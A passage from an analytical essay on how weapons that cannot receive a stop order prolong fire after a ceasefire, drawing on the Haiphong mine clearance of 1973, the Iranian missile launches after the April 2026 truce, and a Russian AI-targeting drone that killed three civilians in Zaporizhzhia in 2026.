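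If the interval is cut to seconds, any drone that jamming has cut off will attack after the deadline, and the other side may take this for bad faith. An order like Bland's would help with this too. Headquarters could forbid new attacks immediately, let the weapons defend their own side for another half hour, and use that time to reach the ones that had not acknowledged the order. The order would have to forbid attacks explicitly. Haan held his division back even though Pershing's message did not forbid attacks, but software with a standing instruction to take ground until the ceasefire would keep attacking until the last second.

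## Clearing American mines from North Vietnamese waters, 1973

When the United States agreed to end its war with North Vietnam in January 1973, thousands of American mines lay in North Vietnamese waters, and none could receive commands. They were simple automated weapons that exploded when a sensor detected something like a passing ship. American planners had foreseen having to clear the mines, so they built in timers to destroy or disable them. North Vietnam still wanted proof that its ports were safe, and the Americans used that as leverage.

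### The mining of May 1972

On the morning of 9 May 1972, nine aircraft from the carrier *Coral Sea* dropped 36 mines in the approaches to Haiphong, the port that handled most of North Vietnam's imported war material and all of its fuel. According to a Navy chronology on HistoryCentral, the first mine was dropped at 8:59 and the last at 9:01. The mines were 1,000-pound Mark 52s, which reacted to a ship's magnetism and noise. Over eight months, American forces laid 108 mines of this type and more than 11,000 Mark 36 Destructors, 500-pound bombs with a very sensitive magnetic or acoustic fuse.

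The Navy had to choose all of the mines' settings before the aircraft took off. The petty officer in charge of assembling the first batch recalled in Navy Times' *Inside America's daring plan to mine Haiphong Harbor* (2020) that his superiors gave him a stack of papers with the settings. One setting kept the mines inactive for their first 72 hours so that neutral ships could leave. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 070*, only one British and four Soviet ships did. Another 27 stayed in Haiphong for the rest of the year. Such a delay could complicate a ceasefire, because a mine dropped an hour before the ceasefire began would become active almost three days into it.

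The mines also had a second timer. The U.S. Navy's *Damn the Torpedoes*, a history of its mine clearance, quotes an officer who said the vast majority would destroy themselves after a given time and the rest would go inert (the Navy's term is "sterilisation"). The planners chose mines the Navy could clear with magnetic equipment alone. They expected North Vietnam to demand clearance, and they believed a 1907 treaty required it.

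Until its timer ran out, a mine would explode if anything triggered its sensor. On 4 August 1972, American aircrews reported some two dozen explosions within 30 seconds in a minefield near Hon La, with no ships to account for them. The Navy eventually blamed a solar storm, which had disturbed the Earth's magnetic field enough to set off the fuses. *Space Weather in Wartime* (2018) reported that Delores Knipp of the University of Colorado and her colleagues had found the episode in declassified Navy records. The storm made many weapons with the same type of sensor fail at once, much as jamming can. During a ceasefire, such explosions could look like a coordinated attack.

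### What the Paris protocol required

The United States and North Vietnam signed a separate protocol on the mines on 27 January 1973, along with the main peace agreement. Its text is in CVCE's *Agreement on Ending the War and Restoring Peace in Vietnam* (2001). Article 1 required the United States to clear all the mines it had placed in North Vietnam's territorial waters, ports, harbours and waterways, by removing, permanently deactivating or destroying them. Clearance was to begin at midnight GMT that night, when the ceasefire in South Vietnam took effect.

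Where North Vietnam asked, the Americans had to remove or destroy the mines. If neither was possible, they could deactivate the mines but had to mark their positions clearly. Removal or destruction was preferable because a deactivated mine still lies on the seabed and looks the same as a live one.

The protocol also required both sides to share information. The United States had to hand over minefield maps and details of the types, numbers and properties of the mines. North Vietnam had to supply its charts and identify any known hazards. The Americans were to report on the progress of clearance in each area and issue a communiqué at the end. But the protocol did not provide for an independent inspector, so North Vietnam depended heavily on what the Americans told it and what it could see for itself.

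The Paris protocol made the United States responsible for every mine, and the Americans had to clear them whether or not an explosion counted as an attack. This avoided an argument about whose fault an explosion would be. An American planning paper held by the National Security Archive had claimed that mining was not an offensive act because nobody directed the weapons at a specific target. It treated any damage to a ship as self-inflicted, since the captain had chosen to enter mined waters. A government could make the same argument about an autonomous drone that attacks a vehicle after a ceasefire, but its rival would be unlikely to accept it.

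### Operation End Sweep

The American clearance force, Task Force 78, sailed from the Philippines on 28 January. Its commander, Rear Admiral Brian McCauley, met his North Vietnamese counterpart in Haiphong on 5 February, and four minesweepers began work off the coast the next day. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *U.S. Mining and Mine Clearance in North Vietnam*, the operation eventually used 47 ships and 31 large helicopters.

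The helicopters towed equipment that imitated a ship's magnetic field, so that any live mine would explode behind the aircraft. Some pulled a heavy sled on hydrofoils. Others pulled a magnetised pipe filled with styrofoam, which a Navy scientist had devised because the sleds were scarce and the borrowed Marine pilots had little experience towing them. The helicopters made only a few passes, which the Navy called a check sweep, where planners knew the mines' timers had run out. The planners scheduled a more thorough clearance sweep where they were unsure. McCauley's staff timed the work so that crews entered areas where the mines had already gone inert, which kept the crews safe but left few mines to explode.

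The first helicopter swept Haiphong's main channel on 27 February. Nixon suspended the operation the next day because North Vietnam was slow to release American prisoners of war. Sweeping resumed on 6 March, and for three days nothing exploded. American and North Vietnamese journalists began to comment on this. One mine exploded on 9 March, and a camera on the helicopter recorded it. The U.S. Navy history describes it as the only mine known to have exploded during the sweep of Haiphong.

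Three days without an explosion could have meant that the mines were dead or that the equipment was not working. The explosion on 9 March showed that the equipment could set off a live mine and that at least one mine was still live 41 days after the agreement. Its timer may have failed or may not yet have run out.

For its other demonstration, the Navy sailed a ship through the channel. It filled the *Washtenaw County*, an old landing ship, with polyurethane foam to keep it afloat if a mine went off, and a crew of six volunteers stayed on the upper deck. The ship made eight passages in April. If a live mine had a one-in-three chance of reacting to each passage, there would be a two-in-three chance of no reaction to a single passage, but only about a 4 percent chance of no reaction to any of the eight. The result applied only to the channel, not to the thousands of mines elsewhere along the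 coast.

On 17 April the United States withdrew the task force again, this time in protest at North Vietnamese ceasefire violations in Laos and Cambodia. The suspension lasted two months. Nixon had treated the mines as leverage from the start, announcing that they would stay until North Vietnam released all American prisoners. The foreword to the Naval Historical Center's *Operation End Sweep* says that Washington saw the sweep as a way to influence North Vietnam's behaviour, but that Hanoi continued to wage war against South Vietnam throughout. The leverage therefore seems to have had limited effect.

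Minesweeping was also odd leverage, because the mines were expiring whether or not anybody swept them. On 13 June the two governments signed a communiqué that required the Americans to resume sweeping within a week and finish within a month. The American negotiators could easily promise this, since every mine had by then passed its latest sterilisation date. For at least the end of the suspension, then, the United States was mainly withholding proof that the ports were safe. This still gave it some leverage, because an expired minefield can keep ships away for as long as shipowners think it may be live.

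Sweeping resumed on 18 June. Two days later the task force finished checking Haiphong's main channel, and the *Washtenaw County* made a final run to show that the channel was safe. The Naval Historical Center's *USS Washtenaw County* includes a photograph of that run. The operation ended in July, after the task force completed the agreed number of sweeps in every port. The two sides could not have used a count of destroyed mines to decide when the work was finished, because most of the mines had exploded by themselves or gone inert unobserved.

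The clearance cost nearly $21 million, including two lost helicopters, which was more than twice the cost of laying the mines. McCauley said its objective had been "largely accomplished prior to laying the mines", when the Navy set the self-destruct times. He also warned against drawing general conclusions from the operation. The Americans knew where the mines were and how they were set because they had laid them. The magnetised pipe would not have worked against a more sophisticated design.

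### Rules for weapons that outlast a war

The 1907 treaty that the planners had in mind was Hague Convention VIII, whose text the Office of the Historian publishes. Under Article 5, each power undertakes to do its utmost at the close of the war to remove the mines it has laid. A power that has anchored mines off an enemy's coast must tell the enemy where they are, and each power must clear its own waters as soon as it can. Article 5 does not make clear who must clear a minefield laid off an enemy port. The Paris protocol settled this by giving the job to the United States.

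Other articles of the 1907 convention deal with mines that nobody can control. A floating mine must become harmless within an hour after the person who laid it loses control of it, and an anchored mine must become harmless as soon as it breaks loose. The warring states promise only to do their utmost to make anchored mines that stay in place harmless "within a limited time". An attack drone that has lost contact with its operators is more like a floating mine, because it can still move.

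The convention covers only mines that explode on contact, and applies only if every state in the war is a party to it. *1907 Hague Convention VIII Relative to the Laying of Automatic Submarine Contact Mines*, a legal study, concludes that the convention has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, though it has influenced customary law. Its wording did not cover the mines at Haiphong, which reacted to magnetism and sound.

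States later agreed on numerical limits for some mines on land. UNMAS's *Amended Protocol II* (1996) gives the text of their agreement, an addition to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that covers anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance, for example by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10 percent of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. The protocol does not apply to anti-ship mines, but in a field of 11,000, the same limits would have allowed up to 1,100 to remain unexploded after 30 days and up to 11 to still work after 120.

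The backup disables the mine by irreversibly exhausting a component it needs, such as its battery. This is a good principle for a safety device because the weapon stops working by default, whereas a self-destruct charge has to fire correctly. A drone that runs down its battery meets the same standard, but a ground robot that recharged from a solar panel would need some other limit.

### Choosing how long a timer should run

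A timer works without a radio link, but whoever sets it has to guess how long the war will last. If the timer is too long, the weapon keeps attacking after a ceasefire. A shorter timer reduces that risk, but the weapon may expire while its owner still wants it. A minefield with 30-day timers needs replacing about twelve times a year, and aircrews have to fly back into enemy defences each time.

A government that lays 30-day mines can have none live on the day of a planned ceasefire if it stops laying them a month before and the timers work. If it has been laying them at a steady rate, stopping 15 days before would halve the number still live. US aircraft instead laid more mines at Haiphong in the winter of 1972, when the Paris talks broke down. This increased the pressure on North Vietnam, but it probably also delayed when the last mine would expire.

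Headquarters could give automated weapons that can receive messages, such as drones, permission to attack for 24 hours at a time and renew it each day with a signed message. To stop the force, headquarters would stop sending renewals, and even drones that had lost contact would stop attacking within a day. But an enemy could disarm the force during the war by jamming the renewals. Commanders who expected heavy jamming would therefore want permissions that lasted for weeks, and their drones would also be the most likely to miss a direct order to stop.

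The other side would also have to believe that the drones' permission to attack had expired. North Vietnam could treat a ship's safe passage through the channel at Haiphong as evidence that the channel was clear, because the mines stayed where aircraft had dropped them. Drones can move after an inspection, and their owner can renew their permission to attack with a single message.

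## Iranian missile units after the ceasefire of 8 April 2026

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. Iran answered with missiles and drones against Israel and the Gulf Arab states. Early on 8 April, Tehran time, the two sides agreed to a two-week ceasefire, but Iranian weapons kept arriving in the Gulf that day, and drones were still arriving the next day. Unlike the mines off Haiphong, Iran's missile crews could receive an order to stop, but their government had prepared them to fight without orders.

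### Instructions given in advance

Iran's main missile force is the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guards), which exists alongside the regular army. General Mohammad Jafari introduced the mosaic defence doctrine in 2005, and the Guards reorganised into 31 commands. According to *Operation Epic Fury/Roaring Lion is an IW Showcase* (Searle, 2026), each of Iran's 31 provinces controls its own forces and may use all of them, including missiles aimed at neighbouring countries. Each commander has three or four successors named in advance, so killing a commander does not leave the post empty.

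Carvalho and Rego (2026), in *Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command*, argue that Iran did not put the doctrine into effect until 2026, and that it did so because of its twelve-day war with Israel in June 2025. Israel had set out to kill senior commanders within the first 48 hours. Iran's salvos became less coordinated as the war went on, partly because it had lost launchers and, Carvalho and Rego think, partly because it had lost generals. Iran therefore had good reason to arrange for crews to keep firing if they lost contact with headquarters.

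Early in the 2026 war, Iran's foreign ministry said that its military units were now independent and somewhat isolated, and "acting based on general instructions given to them in advance" (quoted in the Soufan Center's *An Already Tenuous Ceasefire in Iran Hovers on the Verge of Collapse*, 2026). The statement describes pre-delegation, giving units authority and instructions beforehand so that they can fight without further orders. It was also convenient for diplomats speaking to neighbours whose refineries were on fire.

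The crews were probably not cut off completely. Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute told the Financial Times' *Military briefing* (2026) that local commanders knew what to do without orders but still needed some kind of command infrastructure. He thought they might be using field telephones or even messengers, because the enemy would intercept radio and mobile phone signals. Messengers can deliver an order to stop firing, but it may take them hours.

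### From the announcement to the order

President Trump had given Iran until 8 p.m. Washington time on 7 April (3:30 a.m. on 8 April in Tehran) to accept a deal or face devastating strikes. He announced the ceasefire less than two hours before the deadline, according to 2 News (2026), or just under an hour before it, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). The announcement therefore came between 1:30 and about 2:40 a.m. in Tehran.

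Trump agreed to suspend the bombing on condition that Iran opened the Strait of Hormuz, the main route for Gulf oil. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said Iranian forces would cease operations if attacks on Iran stopped (Michigan Public, *U.S. and Iran agree to 2-week ceasefire*, 2026). On Wednesday it was unclear when the ceasefire would start (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S., Israel and Iran agree to a two-week ceasefire but attacks resume*, 2026). Israeli media, cited by Chronicle.lu, expected it to begin once Iran reopened the strait, and Iranian attacks to continue until then. *Operations Epic Fury and Roaring Lion* (Cicurel, Tobin and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US think-tank JINSA, puts the start at 8 p.m. Washington time on 8 April, apparently a slip for the 7th.

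About two hours after Trump's announcement, Iranian state television read out an order from the new Supreme Leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, for all military branches to cease fire. Iran International's *Iran’s supreme leader orders all military units to cease fire* (2026) relayed CNN's report of the order at 4:44 a.m. Tehran time. There was no public order to stop before that broadcast, so a crew that fired in those two hours may have been following its instructions. Sinar Daily's *In case you missed it* (2026) reported that Israel's military warned of incoming missiles moments after Trump's post. The military detected more launches over an hour later. Cluster munitions from one missile wounded two teenagers and a 12-year-old boy in southern Israel.

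The Americans seem to have stopped faster. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that US forces had carried out 800 strikes on Tuesday night. On Wednesday morning a B-52 bomber returned to its base in England with its weapons still under its wings, so its crew was probably recalled in flight. Israel struck Iran again after the ceasefire took effect and paused shortly afterwards, according to Cicurel and colleagues. Iranians in several cities reported hearing explosions after the ceasefire was due to start.

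*Ceasefire is threatened as Israel expands Lebanon strikes and Iran closes strait* (Mroue, Gambrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that Iran then stopped firing on Israel and the Gulf states for a time before hostilities appeared to restart. An oil refinery on Iran's Lavan Island was attacked at around 10 a.m. (the time is from Lokmat Times' *Iranian Oil Refinery in Lavan Island Targeted Within Hours of Ceasefire*, 2026). Soon afterwards, air defences in the United Arab Emirates fired at a barrage of Iranian missiles. Kuwait reported serious damage to three power and desalination plants and counted 28 drones, apparently starting its count at 8 a.m. local time (8:30 in Tehran). At about 1 p.m. Saudi time, a weapon that one source described as a drone hit a pumping station on the pipeline that carries Saudi oil to the Red Sea.

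In its special report of 9 April 2026, the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) found that Iran, the United States and Israel had not exchanged fire since its previous report closed on the 8th. The three countries had therefore stopped attacking each other within about a day. But Bahrain and Kuwait, which had taken no part in negotiating the truce, each reported seven more drones on 9 April.

### Counting the launches

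Cicurel and colleagues count 155 missiles and drones that Iran fired at Israel and the Gulf states on 8 April after the ceasefire took effect, and 14 drones on 9 April. The first number is probably too high. Long War Journal's *Despite ceasefire, Iran and its militias continue attacking regional states* (2026) lists what each Arab government reported for the whole of 8 April, and those figures add up to 158. The ceasefire began a few hours into that day, so the count of 155 very likely includes some earlier fire.

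| State | Reported for 8 April | Reported as after the ceasefire |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 17 ballistic missiles, 35 drones | 17 ballistic missiles, 35 drones |
| Kuwait | 4 ballistic missiles, 42 drones | 28 drones |
| Bahrain | 6 missiles, 31 drones | No separate figure |
| Saudi Arabia | 5 ballistic missiles, 9 drones | No separate figure |
| Qatar | 7 missiles, and others without a number | 7 ballistic missiles, and drones without a number |
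| Jordan | 2 missiles | No separate figure |

The counts in the right-hand column add up to 87 weapons. Even this total may include some weapons fired before the ceasefire. Long War Journal lists three injuries at an Emirati gas plant under 8 April, but Alma Center's *Daily Report* (2026) places the strike that caused them before the ceasefire.

The same daily lists give 68 weapons for 7 April and 138 for 3 April, the next-highest day of that week. The comparison is rough because governments gave no figures for several barrages, but Iran seems to have fired more on the day of the ceasefire than on any of the six days before it. Crews that had merely missed the order would probably have kept firing at their usual rate.

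### Why the firing went on

Some of the weapons may have been in flight when the order went out. A ballistic missile from Iran reaches Israel in well under half an hour, while a slow attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour covers 500 kilometres in just under three hours. Weapons already in flight could explain some of the warnings in the first hours, but not the strike on the Saudi pipeline or the drones of 9 April, which came even later. A drone launched before the 4 a.m. order would have had to fly about 1,700 kilometres to hit the pipeline when it was struck, which is farther than the distance from Iran to the pipeline's Red Sea end.

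Late orders are a more plausible explanation. Iran had said on 7 April that word of the ceasefire would take time to reach its units. Hegseth said that ceasefires sometimes take time to take hold, and joked that Iran should find a carrier pigeon for its troops in remote places. According to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth touts ‘overwhelming victory’ in Iran as military takes backseat during ceasefire*, he blamed the decentralised structure of Iran's military. American attacks had also made the order harder to deliver. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, claimed that US forces had destroyed more than 2,000 command-and-control nodes.

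The crews also had reason to distrust an order that did arrive. Searle mentions reports that the Americans hijacked Iranian officials' phones during the rescue of downed airmen and sent false messages to get the Iranians to call off their search. A commander who had heard about this might want more than a phone call or a television announcement before he stopped firing. He would have been in Warrington's position in the Sunda Strait, except that a genuine order and a fake one could now reach him on the same telephone. If lateness were the whole explanation, though, the firing should have tailed off as the news spread, but there was a lull and then more attacks.

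Some commanders may have received the order and rejected it, a possibility that the Soufan Center raised on 9 April but described as unclear. President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran's top leaders had agreed to the ceasefire unanimously, but his statement did not cover the officers running 31 separate commands. In its report of 18 April, ISW judged that the Guards' commander, Ahmad Vahidi, and his inner circle had probably taken control of both the military response and the negotiating position within the previous 48 hours. That suggests a struggle over policy ten days into the truce, but it does not show that any missile unit disobeyed on the first morning.

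Iran's state broadcaster said that the attacks on the Emirates and Kuwait were retaliation for the strike on Lavan. Mizan, the Iranian judiciary's news agency, said that Emirati Mirage jets had attacked the island, according to Iran International's *Iran hints at UAE role in post-truce attack on Lavan Island* (2026). A US defence official told Axios that the United States had not carried out the strike.

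The timing fits this explanation for the Emirates, where the barrage came soon after the Lavan refinery was hit. It fits Kuwait less well, because Kuwait's count began an hour and a half before the refinery was hit, and it cannot explain the missiles fired at Israel during the night. Iran also had a motive to claim retaliation even if the claim was false, because it would otherwise have had to admit that it could not control its own missiles. Even if the attacks were retaliation, Tehran may not have ordered them. Araghchi had made the ceasefire conditional on an end to attacks on Iran, so a provincial commander who heard about Lavan could have decided on his own that the condition had not been met.

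Cicurel and colleagues are probably right to think that degraded command and deliberate pressure on the talks both contributed to the attacks. The missing order is enough to explain the night launches at Israel, while the barrage at the Emirates looks deliberate. The cause of the remaining attacks is much less certain.

Launch times sorted by command would distinguish these explanations quite well. If orders had arrived late, each command would have stopped firing at a different time and not resumed. If some commanders had refused to stop, a few commands would have kept firing for days after the rest, and dismissals would perhaps have followed. If Tehran had ordered retaliation, many commands would have stopped firing by dawn and several would have resumed together after 10 a.m. The United States probably has much of this information for ballistic missiles, because its satellites can detect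 the heat of their launches. Hegseth said that his forces were monitoring events in real time.

On 8 April, Iran-backed militias in Iraq promised to suspend their own attacks for two weeks. But in its report of 21 April 2026, ISW judged it very unlikely that the militias would attack neighbouring states against Iran's wishes, and inferred that Iran had not told them to stop. Some of the drones that reached the Gulf after the truce may therefore have come from groups that the Supreme Leader's order did not cover.

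The truce survived its first two days, whatever the cause of the attacks. The United States could have called them a serious violation and resumed bombing. Instead, Hegseth's joke about the pigeon gave Iran an excuse for them, and Pakistan's prime minister, who had mediated, asked everyone to show restraint. The United States could be patient partly because the late fire was falling on other countries.

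### The dispute over Lebanon

On the same day, Israel struck more than 100 targets in Lebanon within ten minutes. Lebanon's civil defence counted at least 254 dead. Pakistan had said the ceasefire covered Lebanon, where Israel was fighting the Iranian-backed group Hezbollah. Israel and the United States said it did not. Vice President JD Vance called Iran's belief that Lebanon was included a "legitimate misunderstanding". Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz again in response.

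This was a disagreement about the ceasefire's terms. Israeli pilots had received their orders and carried them out accurately, so better radios or more obedient units would not have helped. The danger would be greater with automated forces, because each side could program its weapons with its own reading of the agreement, and the war would continue even though both forces followed their instructions exactly. Negotiators would have to compare the actual instructions, including the map of places where attacks must stop, before anyone announced a truce.

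### The ceasefire of June 2025

The twelve-day war of 2025 also ended with firing after a deadline, although Iran had not yet decentralised its command. Trump announced on 23 June that Iran would stop first and Israel twelve hours later. Araghchi offered to halt Iran's attacks if Israel stopped by 4 a.m. Tehran time on the 24th. Nearly an hour after that deadline, Israel's military warned that Iran had launched missiles, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025).

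About seven hours after the first announcement, Trump posted that the ceasefire was in effect. Israel confirmed only about an hour later that it had agreed, according to Full Fact's *What do we know about the Israel-Iran ceasefire timeline*. Each side then accused the other of violations. Trump publicly told Israel to bring its pilots home. He also complained to reporters that he had given Israel twelve hours and it had dropped an enormous load of bombs in the first hour (Fox News, *Timeline*, 2025).

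A staggered start is even worse than the shared six-hour wait of 1918, when commanders attacked until the last minute. It requires one side to hold its fire while the other may still be attacking, and any missile fired in the interval can be taken as either a violation or a legitimate final strike. The late launches also show that decentralised command can't fully explain those of 2026, since even a government with tighter control over its missiles may want to fire last.

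### From April to December 2026

Iran did not fire on Israel again until 7 June, although in the meantime it launched missiles and drones at Gulf states and said it was aiming at American forces there. Chehayeb, Ammar and colleagues (2026) report in *Israel says Iran launched missiles in first bombardment since fragile ceasefire* that Hezbollah fired into northern Israel, Israel then bombed the suburbs of Beirut, and Iran, which had threatened to respond to an attack there, did so with missiles that night.

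*Israel and Iran exchange missile fire threatening Middle East truce* (Myre, 2026) reports that Iran fired nearly 30 ballistic missiles in all and that dozens of Israeli aircraft struck back. On 8 June Trump demanded that both stop. Iran's military announced a halt shortly afterwards, and an Israeli official said Israel would stop attacking Iran too. By June, Iran's leaders seem to have been able to start and stop missile attacks when they chose. This is only weak evidence about their control in April, because they had had two months to repair their communications.

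Washington and Tehran signed a 60-day memorandum at Versailles on 17 June. Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026) says that it realistically lasted little more than a week. In late June the two governments agreed to halt another round of attacks (RFE/RL, *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say*), but by 12 August ISW (2026) was writing of a "resumption of war". The memorandum expired on 17 August without a permanent deal, according to Scripps News' *US-Iran 60-day ceasefire agreement expires with no permanent deal in sight* (2026).

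In mid-November, Trump was holding off on renewed bombing and relying on a naval blockade, according to Khaleej Times' *Insight — Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). On 1 December, AFP's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks, despite months-long break* (2026) reported that US-Iran talks were still stalled and that Iran had said several ships had hit mines in the Strait of Hormuz.

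### Pre-delegation and autonomy

People launched Iran's missiles and drones, so the war was not a test of autonomous weapons. But a crew with pre-delegated authority, like an autonomous drone that has lost contact, keeps fighting when it receives no orders. Iran wanted this because a force that stops whenever it loses contact with headquarters can be beaten by bombing headquarters, as Israel had nearly managed in 2025. However, an enemy who destroys headquarters may also destroy the quickest means of ending the war.

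The analogy between missile crews and automated forces is imperfect because crews can use their judgment. A missile commander could hear the news on television, notice that the bombing had stopped, and wait an hour before firing again. He could also decide that the truce was a betrayal and ignore it. A drone can do these things only if its makers designed it to. Crews also fire more slowly. Two hours passed between Trump's post and the Supreme Leader's order, and a large automated force could have launched thousands of drones in that time without disobeying any order.

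Instructions given in advance can cover when to stop. Each command, or each drone, could hold the key for verifying a cryptographically signed ceasefire order and listen for that order on ordinary broadcast frequencies, without replying or revealing its position. Iran could then have given the signed order to the Americans, who had working satellites and aircraft all over the region, to broadcast to the crews they had cut off.

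## The drone with no radio link at Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

On 6 July 2026 Russian forces launched about six small fixed-wing drones at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city 14 kilometres from the front line. According to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, one of them missed its target, hit the wall of an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering there. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. Iran's missile crews in April could have heard about the ceasefire on television, but these drones had no radio link to their operators, so no order could reach them after takeoff.

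### How investigators established that it was autonomous

Nearly all the public evidence comes from a New York Times investigation, Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, published on 24 August. Ukrainian air-defence commanders, drone specialists and forensic investigators had examined wreckage from this attack and others in the city. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists their evidence that AI guided the drones. The Molniya drones carried video cameras but no antennas, and none of the group was transmitting. In drones of this kind, investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, a consumer product that costs a few hundred dollars. The data on the minicomputer was not encrypted, so the experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course and read the code that set which kinds of object it would attack. The drone that killed the three civilians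 was probably heading for propane tanks.

A missing antenna proves little by itself. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian version of the investigation, notes that a drone on a preset route could also fly without an antenna, though it would not need an Nvidia chip. The chip is not conclusive either, since a drone could use one just to compare the ground with stored images. The code is the best evidence, but the public has only the Ukrainian side's description of it. Reporters photographed the modules in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what they were, but Meduza points out that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three.

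Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think-tank, called this the first documented case in which a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killed civilians. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) also describes the deaths as the first of their kind inflicted by Russia. Ukraine may have killed people this way earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports a drone maker's claim that Ukraine sent ten fully autonomous quadcopters to the front in 2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes the deployment as a test near the town of Chasiv Yar and treats the report as unconfirmed.

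Ukraine has since tested such weapons. Its former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the Times that the country had recently used a fully autonomous system against fuel depots and military equipment in Crimea and had killed no civilians. A ceasefire would therefore have to cover autonomous drones on both sides.

### When a person picks the target

More commonly, an operator finds and designates a target, and software steers the drone for the last few seconds, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy. The ICRC does not count such a drone as an autonomous weapon, because a person has already chosen the target. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. Hindustan Times reports that in the ministry's tests that month, each drone had to lock on to a moving vehicle from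 at least 500 metres away and hit it without the pilot touching the controls.

At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. An order to cease fire can stop the attack if it reaches the operator before they designate a target. If the link fails after that, the residual fire lasts about 18 seconds.

People chose the petrol station, and the software selected what to hit when the drone got there. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at Kharkiv's aviation institute, called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had been trained in virtual reality to follow certain objects. It had no radio link, so it could not receive an order to stop. An artillery shell cannot receive one either, but the drone took longer to arrive and its operators did not know exactly where it would land.

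Armies remove the radio because both sides jam signals so heavily that many radio-controlled drones fail before they reach their targets, and because a radio link can reveal where the operator is. Other ways around jamming keep the drone connected. Russia uses drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and it has built networks in which nearby drones relay each other's signals. A stop order could travel along either. The cable would be especially useful in a ceasefire because jamming doesn't affect it, so the operator can usually call off the attack until the last moment.

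It would be hard to write a ceasefire that allowed one kind of drone and banned the other. Hindustan Times notes that a last-mile drone and one that picks its own target can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. An inspector could not tell two such drones apart by looking at them.

### Stopping the launch crews

If Russia and Ukraine had agreed on a ceasefire while the six drones were in the air, Russia could not have stopped them. But if they flew at 100 kilometres an hour from a site 10 kilometres behind the front, they would have reached the city in under 15 minutes. For weapons like this, the time to silence is the time it takes to reach the last launch crew, plus one short flight.

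So the order has to go to the crews. Ukrainian officials said that Russia launched the drones in waves, so an order that arrived between two waves would have prevented the second. But a crew that stops launching still has its remaining drones and might be able to attack again within a few minutes. A ceasefire meant to last would have to keep the drones away from the crews, or at least separate from their warheads. Even then, proving that a side had given up all its drones would be difficult, since even students can buy the computer the drones use.

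The launching side might also not know what its own drones had done. These drones could not report back, though Russian forces often send reconnaissance drones to film strikes. If a ceasefire grounded the reconnaissance drones, the launching side would probably first learn of a late attack when the enemy accused it. The wreckage could help settle the matter, as it did in July, but only if the module survived and investigators could read it. Some of the Russian drones failed to explode and stayed largely intact, which helps investigators, but a drone with a live warhead can still kill someone after the ceasefire.

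### Eleven hours in the air

Long-range attack drones are a bigger problem. Take one that flies 2,000 kilometres at 185 kilometres an hour, which is roughly the performance usually quoted for Iran's Shahed-136:

$$\frac{2{,}000 \text{ km}}{185 \text{ km/h}} \approx 10.8 \text{ hours}$$

If a crew launches such a drone one minute before the order arrives and nobody can recall it, the residual fire lasts almost eleven hours. At a steady launch rate, the number of drones in the air equals that rate multiplied by the flight time. The table below assumes that a force launches 100 drones an hour, all at targets the same distance away.

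| Distance to target | Flight time | Drones in the air when launches stop |
|---|---|---|
| 200 km | 1 h 5 min | 108 |
| 500 km | 2 h 42 min | 270 |
| 1,000 km | 5 h 24 min | 541 |
| 2,000 km | 10 h 49 min | 1,081 |

To arrive before the deadline, each drone must be launched at least its full flight time beforehand. The Treaty of Ghent set later deadlines for distant waters because news took longer to reach ships there. With drones, both sides could keep a single deadline and stop launches at the most distant targets first. But they would need to agree on the deadline at least eleven hours ahead, which would give short-range crews almost twice as long for last-minute attacks as armies had in 1918.

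A radio receiver would let operators recall the drone during part of its flight. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, describes a Shahed-136 variant with a modem that lets operators control it manually from up to 150 kilometres away, and possibly from farther if other aircraft relay the signal. If the only transmitter is at the launch site, the drone flies out of range after 49 minutes, and nobody can recall it during the remaining ten hours. Transmitters near the front or along the route would cover more of the flight.

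A government that cannot recall its drones could still give the enemy their routes and expected arrival times, so that the other side could shoot them down or move people out of the way. A government that expected to fight again would be reluctant to do this, because it would reveal something about how the drones get past air defences. But it would be strong evidence of good faith, since a government that secretly wanted the strikes to succeed would have little reason to help the enemy stop them.

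### Drones that wait for targets

Some drones patrol an area or wait for a target and are only occasionally in contact with headquarters. Loitering munitions are expendable aircraft that circle over an area until they find something to attack. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, catalogued 24 types and found that manufacturers advertise most of them with a two-way datalink and the ability to abort a strike. Israel's Harpy, which attacks air-defence radars, is an exception, and many analysts class it as autonomous. Bode and Watts warn that public information is too limited to tell how much control operators have. An operator can abort a strike only while the datalink works.

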